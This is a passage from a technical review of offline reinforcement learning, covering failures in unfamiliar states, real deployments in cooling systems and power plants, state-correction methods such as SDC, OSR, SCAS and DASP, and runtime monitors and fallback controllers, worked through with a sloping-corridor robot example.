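Shortening the chain helped on the large tasks too. Park and colleagues combined longer look-ahead with a policy that first chooses an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. Only this approach made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them. Longer look-ahead carries its own risk because it assumes that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over each short segment. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can also discard information that no later step can restore.

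Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor performance to a different value error. They studied policies that must reach any given goal, and found that an ordinary network can give a high value to a position just across a wall from the goal, even though the route to the goal is long. A network that represents values as distances between learned descriptions of states and goals made fewer of these errors. The full method, which uses this network, had the best results on 20 of 22 datasets.

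This error is also a failure to generalise, but in the Q-function rather than the policy. It would make OPEX push the robot towards the wall. The papers in this dispute therefore agree on more than their headline claims suggest. The 2025 paper calls its findings complementary to those of the 2024 paper, and describes the horizon as an obstacle that remains once generalisation is less of a problem. On medium-length tasks with decent value estimates, poor actions in the states a policy visits seem to hurt performance most. On very long tasks, the value estimates may not be good enough for those actions to matter.

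### Cooling systems, power stations and hospitals

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of real use. Their controller learned from recorded operating data and ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. It used about 9 and 13 per cent less energy at the two sites than the existing rule-based controllers, and kept within the systems' limits. One of their methods for comparing the controllers fairly was to alternate them from day to day, so that both ran in similar weather.

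The controller was not purely offline, because it deliberately tried some uncertain actions and retrained every day on all the data collected so far. A state it met for the first time one day was therefore in its training data the next. As safeguards, it discarded actions that it predicted would break a limit and usually avoided actions on which its ensemble of networks disagreed. The building's own management system could also alter any command before it reached the equipment. The savings show that learning from recorded data can work in a real building, but they don't show how well the first day's policy would have performed without updates.

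*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report that offline reinforcement learning achieved energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre. But the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

*DeepThermal* (2021) describes an offline-trained system used in four coal-fired power stations in China. The system recommends settings for burning the coal, and human operators refer to them when they adjust the controls. An operator can ignore a strange recommendation, so the states the plant reaches depend on the operator as well as the policy. This makes the system safer, but its record is weaker evidence of how the policy would perform alone.

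Failures are more visible in robots. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) studies real robot arms that train offline and then practise. It lists accidents such as breaking fragile objects, knocking things out of reach and hitting objects hard enough to damage the arm. The paper groups these failures together because they all require a person to intervene, whether or not an unfamiliar state caused them. For example, an arm might knock a cup off the table because it had never seen the cup there, or because it tried a risky action in a familiar position.

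None of these field results links a failure to an unfamiliar state. Average energy savings and counts of human interventions can't reveal such a state. An investigator would need the sensor readings from before each failure, the training data for comparison, and a cut-off for unfamiliarity chosen in advance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantees of stability or safety for reinforcement learning without a model of the system, which helps explain why operators add other safeguards to such policies.

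Medical studies often involve no deployment. Wanjari tested the sepsis policies on past records, and no patient received the treatments they chose. The version with the distance penalty agreed with the clinicians on 64 per cent of all decisions and on 86 per cent of those in the last few steps of each record. Standard IQL agreed on 69 per cent of all decisions and 75 per cent of those in the last few steps. Like the validation distance, these figures compare a policy's actions with those of experts, here the clinicians, only in states that patients reached under the clinicians' care.

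Measuring the evaluation distance would require data from patients whom the policy had treated. If the policy agrees with the clinicians 64 per cent of the time, independently at each decision, it would match ten consecutive decisions for only about one patient in 85. For the others, the records don't show what would have happened after the policy first chose a different dose. High agreement near the end of a record is also hard to interpret, since some of those patients died.

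### How to split failures by route

Park and colleagues don't say what led their policies into the states where they acted badly. Most robustness tests cover one cause of unfamiliar states at a time, as *RAD* does with starting states and Ayabe and colleagues do with motor faults. These tests show how much a chosen disturbance can reduce performance, but not what share of ordinary failures it causes.

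A simulator that can save and restore its state would allow a direct comparison. Experimenters would set starting points, chance events and disturbances to occur at the rates found in real use, then run the policy for thousands of episodes. In each failed episode, they would find the first unfamiliar state, go back one step and rerun the episode from there many times with a single change, such as replacing the policy's action with a recorded one, redrawing the chance event or removing the disturbance. If the episode began in an unfamiliar state, they would instead move the robot to the nearest recorded start. Reruns with no change would show how many failures disappear by luck.

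The resulting shares may not add up to 100 per cent. On a smooth floor, the loose tile in the sloping corridor causes a crash only if the robot is already more than 0.6 from the centre. Either removing the tile's jolt or keeping the robot within 0.6 of the centre prevents every such crash. The experimenters would therefore have to change the causes in combination as well as one at a time.

The same simulator could measure the effect of unfamiliar states in lost reward instead of distance. An expert would control the robot only while it was outside the data. In the sloping corridor, a robot that starts at 2.2 and follows the policy that repeats its edge action loses about 121 points, including the crash. If the driver takes over outside the data, the robot loses about 13, so poor actions in unfamiliar states account for the other 108. Letting the expert act only *inside* the data would measure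 the loss from mistakes in familiar states, which is zero here because the policy already copies the driver in those states.

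## Can a policy be trained to return to familiar states, or be stopped in time?

On the sloping floor, the driver could rescue a robot at 2.2 that would hit the wall under the learned policy. A deployed robot usually has no driver, but its policy could learn some of the driver's skill in advance. Several offline methods, known collectively as OOD state correction, try to teach that skill from the recorded data alone.

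These methods all take a recorded state s, add a little random noise to get a nearby state ŝ, and predict where the policy's action at ŝ would lead. They then penalize actions that would take the robot away from the recorded states. The noisy state stands in for an unfamiliar one, and the policy is trained to return from it to states like those in the data.

Suppose that in one record the driver is at the edge of the data, x = 1, steers −1 and arrives at 0.5. Noise moves the robot to 1.05. If the policy repeats its edge action, the robot arrives at 0.575, slightly farther out than the driver did. Steering −1.075 would take it to exactly 0.5, so the penalty trains the policy to steer a little harder.

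### What counts as returning

The methods differ mainly in how they define a good place to land. SDC, which Zhang, Shao and colleagues introduced in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trains two models. A dynamics model, M, predicts the next state from a state and an action. A transition model, U, predicts it from the state alone, so it estimates where the driver would have gone. SDC then looks for the policy with the highest estimated value that also satisfies

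average of MMD(M(ŝ, π(ŝ)), U(s)) ≤ η.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of samples differ. Zhang and colleagues draw four predictions from each model and set the limit η to 0.05.

OSR (Jiang et al., 2023) trains an inverse dynamics model, I(a | s, s′), to estimate which action leads from s to s′, and penalises the policy for choosing a different action at ŝ. This avoids predicting states, which is difficult when a state has many dimensions. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the method gives the same policy as matching the next states.

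However, OSR trains the inverse model partly on noisy copies of the records that keep the original action. In the corridor, the model would learn that an action of −1 leads from 1.05 to 0.5, although the correct action is −1.075. OSR would then train the policy roughly to repeat the edge action, which leaves the dividing line near 2.

SDC and OSR treat every recorded next state as equally worth reaching. Mao and colleagues argue that this is a poor target when much of the data shows bad driving, so their method, SCAS, gives more weight to recorded next states with high values.

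DASP, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2026, has no particular destination. It adds a reward for landing where the data are dense:

average of log d(s′),

where d is the density of states in the dataset. A single network both predicts the next state and estimates its density, and the reward stops rising above a threshold, so the policy has no reason to seek out the very densest state. Density shows how often the driver visited a place, not whether it was a good place to be. If the driver had often waited at +1, DASP's reward would favour +1 as well, and the Q-function would have to outweigh it.

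### One training step of SCAS

For a record (s, a, r, s′), SCAS calculates the penalty

exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) · (M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′)²

and trains the policy to maximise

(1 − λ) · Q(s, π(s)) − λ · penalty.

V(s) is the estimated value of following the policy from s. Mao and colleagues use α = 5 and λ = 0.25, and average over 256 records at a time.

We use the record in which the driver goes from 1 to 0.5. We count rewards in tens of points to keep the numbers small, so V(1) = −0.6 and V(0.5) = −0.3. We assume that M has learned the true rule, x′ = 1.5x + u.

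1. Noise moves the robot from 1 to 1.05. (This is much more noise than SCAS really uses.)
2. The policy outputs −1, and M predicts that the robot will land at 0.575.
3. The squared distance from the recorded next state, 0.5, is 0.0056.
4. The weight is exp(5 × 0.3), or about 4.5, so the penalty is 0.025.
5. M also shows that steering farther left would reduce the distance. The algorithm adjusts the policy network slightly in that direction and leaves M unchanged.

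The weight matters when the floor is bumpy. From 1, the driver might equally have landed at 0 after an inward bump or at 1 after an outward one. The weights for landing at 0, 0.5 and 1 are about 20, 4.5 and 1. If the three are equally common, the best compromise is to aim for 0.13 instead of 0.5, which takes steering of −1.45. SCAS can therefore teach the policy to return faster than the driver did. (It caps the weights at 50, so that a few very favourable records don't dominate.)

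### Scores that disagree

The table gives average D4RL scores on the same twelve datasets, which cover three simulated robots and four qualities of data.

| Method | In its own paper | Rerun by Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SDC | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| OSR | 69.2 | 50.6 |
| SCAS | 67.5 | – |
| DASP | 83.2 | – |

OSR beats SCAS on each team's own figures but loses by 17 points when Mao and colleagues rerun it. They used OSR's official code and tuned it for each dataset as the OSR paper specifies. Their rerun still gave OSR a total of 606.7, well below the 708.9 they list for CQL, even though OSR is CQL with a correction term added. The scores alone can't show whether the correction made CQL worse or the rerun missed something that OSR needs.

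The two sets of scores for SDC are similar on average but differ widely on individual datasets. On Hopper's medium-replay data, Zhang and colleagues report 48.2, while the rerun scored 94.8. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, they report 101.3, while the rerun scored 76.3. Different versions of the datasets may explain some of these gaps. Whatever the cause, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one of these methods is better than another.

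DASP's lead is larger, but the weight of its density reward was chosen separately for each robot, while SCAS used the same settings throughout. When Mao and colleagues chose between two values of λ for each dataset, SCAS's average on the nine datasets without random data rose from 85.0 to 89.6. DASP averages 101.0 on those nine, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the AntMaze tasks, the two methods score nearly the same, with averages of 68.6 for DASP and 68.5 for SCAS.

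Adding the SCAS penalty to other methods also raised their average scores on the nine datasets, from 75.4 to 83.9 for CQL, from 76.9 to 81.1 for IQL and from 75.3 to 77.0 for TD3+BC.

Much of this benefit may come from choosing better recorded outcomes, which would help even a robot that never left its data, rather than from recovering from unfamiliar states. Mao and colleagues found that SCAS did much worse on AntMaze without its preference for high-value states, when it only returned to the data. With the preference, it still did well on most tasks even after they removed the Q-function from the policy's objective.

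DASP's recovery tests are more direct. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on medium data and subjected them to 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions, as in the earlier tests of OSR. These are the scores after 20 steps, where OSR-10 is a version of OSR with ten Q-functions:

| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.4 | 34.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| Hopper | 82.1 | 75.5 | 94.7 | 89.5 |
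| Walker2d | 71.8 | 65.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |

DASP scored higher than OSR-10 in seven of the nine tests, but it also started from higher scores. OSR-10 lost a smaller share of its undisturbed score in seven of the nine. DASP's reported losses also look understated. On Walker2d its score fell from 108.6 to 89.1, a drop of 18 per cent, but the paper gives 14.4. If we recalculate all the losses from the scores, OSR-10 loses less in eight tests. So DASP seems to be the better policy overall, but not better at recovering.

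### How far does the lesson reach?

The main objection to these methods is that the training noise is tiny. Mao and colleagues rescale most datasets so that each number in the state has a standard deviation of 1, then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. The driver's offsets in the sloping corridor have a standard deviation of about 10 cm, so the equivalent noise is about 0.3 mm. A full training run uses about 128 million noisy states, and the largest displacement among them would probably be under 2 mm.

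Suppose the policy learns to cancel the extra offset perfectly up to 2 mm beyond the data, and repeats its last action from there on. Its dividing line moves from 60 cm to 60.6 cm. If the network instead continues the trend in a straight line, it steers −2.8 at 2.2 and puts the robot at 0.5 in one step. Both policies have learned all they can from the noise, so whether the robot recovers from a shove still depends on how the network extrapolates.

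Adding more noise does not always help. On four AntMaze tasks, Mao and colleagues got the best results with noise of 0.001 or 0.01. Performance was worse with no noise and dropped sharply at 1. Zhang and colleagues also found that SDC failed when the noise was too large or too small. With a lot of noise, the recorded next state may be impossible to reach from ŝ in one step, and ŝ itself may be a posture that no real robot could take.

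The dynamics model is also limited by learning from the same records as the policy. If it learned the false rule x′ = 0.5x, which fits the original driver's records perfectly, it would predict the same next state whatever the policy did, so the penalty could not train the policy to choose different actions.

Mao and colleagues prove that, without noise, the SCAS penalty restricts a policy to recorded actions. But the proof assumes a tabular model in which any transition missing from the data has probability zero, whereas a neural network predicts a next state for every action, including untried ones. OSR is less exposed to this problem because its target is always close to a recorded action.

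When the data contain varied actions, the models can be quite accurate near the recorded states. Jiang and colleagues compared the actions of a well-trained policy with random actions, both taken from recorded states. On HalfCheetah, their model gave the resulting states an average safety score of 0.64 for the policy's actions and 0.38 for the random ones. The true dynamics gave 0.61 and 0.37. The test covers one step from a familiar state, which is roughly what the training recipe requires, so it doesn't show how the model performs after a hard push.

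A policy trained to correct for small noise can sometimes also recover from states much farther from the data than the noise reaches. SCAS left the hole in the maze data faster than the other methods tested, although its training noise of 0.003 covers almost none of that hole. This may be an easy case, because a point robot in an open room can leave from most of the hole by moving in roughly the same direction. On the running robots, the right correction can depend on every joint.

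### The case for correcting early

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection about distance by predicting only one step ahead, where the model is most accurate, and pulling the agent back as soon as it deviates. If the policy corrects every small deviation, it never has to recover from a large one.

This training works best against the policy's own errors. The penalty applies in familiar states as well as noisy ones, so it discourages actions that lead to states outside the data. If a slightly wrong action takes the robot just outside the data anyway, the policy has been trained on similar states.

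SDC also helps when an agent starts just outside the range of recorded starting points. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a square map two units wide, where an agent had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. All the recorded trips began at a height of 0.8 or below, and the test trips began between 0.8 and 0.9. SDC did far better than CQL and BEAR, which tended to get into trouble by following the recorded behaviour. The same reasoning applies to chance events whose results are only slightly unusual.

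Early correction doesn't help when a single step puts the robot far outside the data, because there is no smaller error to correct first. The charging dock at 2.5, the loose tile that throws the robot 51 cm and the passer-by's trolley all cause jumps of this kind.

A steady wind is an intermediate case. In the 18 cm wind, a policy that fully cancels any offset beyond the edge would come to rest at 1.1, only 3 cm outside the data, instead of hitting the wall. But it would need to have learned that correction over 3 cm, not just 2 mm.

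Whether a policy can return to familiar states depends on how far the robot moves in one step, compared with the distance over which it has learned to correct. In Hopper, the policy chooses a new action every 0.008 seconds, and the robot usually can't move far in that time. In the corridor, an ordinary bump can move the robot 15 cm.

### Making unfamiliar states look worse

Another approach lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states, so that the policy avoids them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, add a term to CQL that training tries to minimise:

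ε · (average value of unfamiliar states − average value of recorded states).

PessORL treats a state as unfamiliar when several dynamics models predict different outcomes. It lowers values most in states where they are both uncertain and high, since the policy is most likely to move toward those states.

How the lower values change the policy's behavior is less clear. Suppose PessORL correctly gives 2.25 a very low value. Steering +0.9 at 0.9 leads there, but no record connects the two, so that low value never enters the training target for that action. It can affect the action only if the network happens to generalize low values to similar inputs. A low value at 2.25 also does not show which way to steer from there, and PessORL trains its policy only on recorded states.

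Li and colleagues prove that their estimates never exceed the true values in any state, but the proof assumes that the learner knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly. They acknowledge that no such bound is possible outside the data when the learner has only samples. MOReL's HALT state is a similar idea, except that an action's consequences do affect its value, because MOReL trains its policy in a learned simulator.

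PessORL had mixed results in experiments. In two mazes, Li and colleagues trained policies on about 1,000 expert trips from a single starting point and tested them from random ones, and PessORL beat all the alternatives. On Hopper's medium data, it scored 76.4 to CQL's 63.0. On HalfCheetah's expert data, however, it scored 71.3, below both CQL (80.2) and plain behavior cloning (94.2). They attribute this shortfall to excessive pessimism, and add that their measure of unfamiliarity may be imprecise in high dimensions.

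### Sounding an alarm

If a policy is unreliable outside its training data, a monitor could detect when it leaves that data and hand control to a simpler controller. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use such detection before deployment. They train several Q-functions to agree on data from an ordinary simulator and disagree on data from a simulator with altered physics, such as different masses or friction. They then measure the disagreement on a small dataset from the place where the robot will work. If it is below a threshold, they consider the policy ready. Otherwise, they widen the range of simulated conditions and train further.

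A check before deployment can keep a policy out of a building it isn't ready for, but it can't help when somebody shoves the robot a month later. Catching that requires a monitor that runs at every step, and the designer has to weigh false alarms against late alarms.

Suppose the corridor robot has a backup controller that steers towards the centre as the driver would, up to a motor limit of 1.2. On a smooth floor, the backup can save the robot from any offset below 2.4. The detector always flags a robot beyond 2, but it also wrongly flags one familiar reading in 20, as a cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training data would. A shove then puts the robot at 2.2. The designer can hand over at the first flag or wait for several in a row:

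| Flags needed in a row | 50-step trips with a false alarm | Offset when the backup takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2.2 | Recovers |
| 2 | 11% | 2.3 | Recovers |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.45 | Hits the wall |

Waiting for a third flag nearly eliminates false alarms, but by then the backup can't save the robot. The table also assumes false flags occur independently. Real sensor readings resemble the ones just before them, so false flags would tend to come in runs, and waiting would prevent fewer false alarms.

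Two flags can be a poor compromise when the danger is rare. If such a shove happens once in 1,000 trips, only about one alarm in 110 is real, and people may start to ignore them. Suppose each false alarm loses 10 points because somebody has to walk over and restart the robot. False alarms then lose an average of 1.1 points per trip, while preventing a 100-point crash once in 1,000 trips saves 0.1. With these penalties, the alarm is worth having only if fewer than one trip in 100 has a false alarm. If a crash could injure someone, its penalty should be far higher than 100 points, and many more false alarms would be acceptable.

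A monitor that checks only positions can also miss a steady wind or a slipped sensor, since the readings may stay familiar. Comparing each movement with the predicted one would detect the 12 cm wind. Bumps hide the wind on any single step, but after about five steps the average error would be more than three times what bumps alone usually produce.

Handing over control also requires a safe fallback. A delivery robot can stop, and a clinician can take over a patient's treatment. But a hopping robot can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller would have to be good at landing from positions the main policy has never seen.

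### Correcting the action instead of replacing it

A milder intervention keeps the policy in control but adjusts its actions. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated chemical reactor that makes polymers and gives off heat. The policy has to start up the reactor and switch it between product grades. The training data came from conventional controllers with randomly varied settings.

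Policies trained with cloning and IQL tended to settle slightly away from the target and controlled the reactor less well near it. Durkin and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to estimate the cost of each action in each state. During operation, their system adjusts the policy's action to lower the estimated cost. This resembles OPEX, except that the cost network must be convex in the action, so the correction cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

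In the corridor, a suitable cost would be the squared next offset, (1.5x + u)². At an offset of 2.2, the policy steers −1. Subtracting a quarter of the cost's gradient with respect to u changes this to −2.15, so the robot lands at 1.15 instead of 2.3.

Durkin and colleagues report that offline policies, particularly with this correction, can outperform traditional control and remain stable in all three scenarios. This is promising for industries that already have years of operating records. But convexity guarantees only that the correction can find the lowest point of the learned cost surface. The cost network learns from historical data, so in an unfamiliar state that point may lie in the wrong direction. The surface is inspired by Lyapunov functions, which engineers often use to certify stability because they provably decrease as the system runs, but there is no such proof for the learned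 surface.

### Learning after deployment

The methods so far treat the policy as finished when training ends. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) argues that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. According to the paper, such a policy needs to remember what has happened since deployment, try uncertain actions, and revise its behaviour when they fail. It can learn without changing the network's parameters, by responding to its recent history or planning with a learned model, or it can update them through test-time training or longer online practice.

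Memory would help most with lasting disturbances. In the 12 cm wind, a policy with a memory of its last few movements could detect that it keeps landing too far right and steer against the drift. It could detect a weak motor in a similar way.

The second ability conflicts with most offline learning. If training gives an unrecorded action almost no probability, the policy will rarely try it and so has little chance to learn that it is good. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors* therefore proposes keeping such actions available and maintaining several possible environments that all fit the data. For the corridor, two obvious candidates are an environment with the true rule and one with the false rule, under which steering does nothing. The robot can tell them apart in about nine steps if it varies its steering by 0.3 to either side near the centre line.

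This is a position paper, so it offers a direction for research more than evidence that adaptive policies recover better. It argues that adaptation is compatible with safety because a policy can stay cautious while it learns. That seems right when mistakes do little harm and the episode is long. But a policy can correct a mistake only if the robot survives it, so it should test the steering near the centre line. At 2.2, the robot is three steps from the wall, which is too close to experiment safely.
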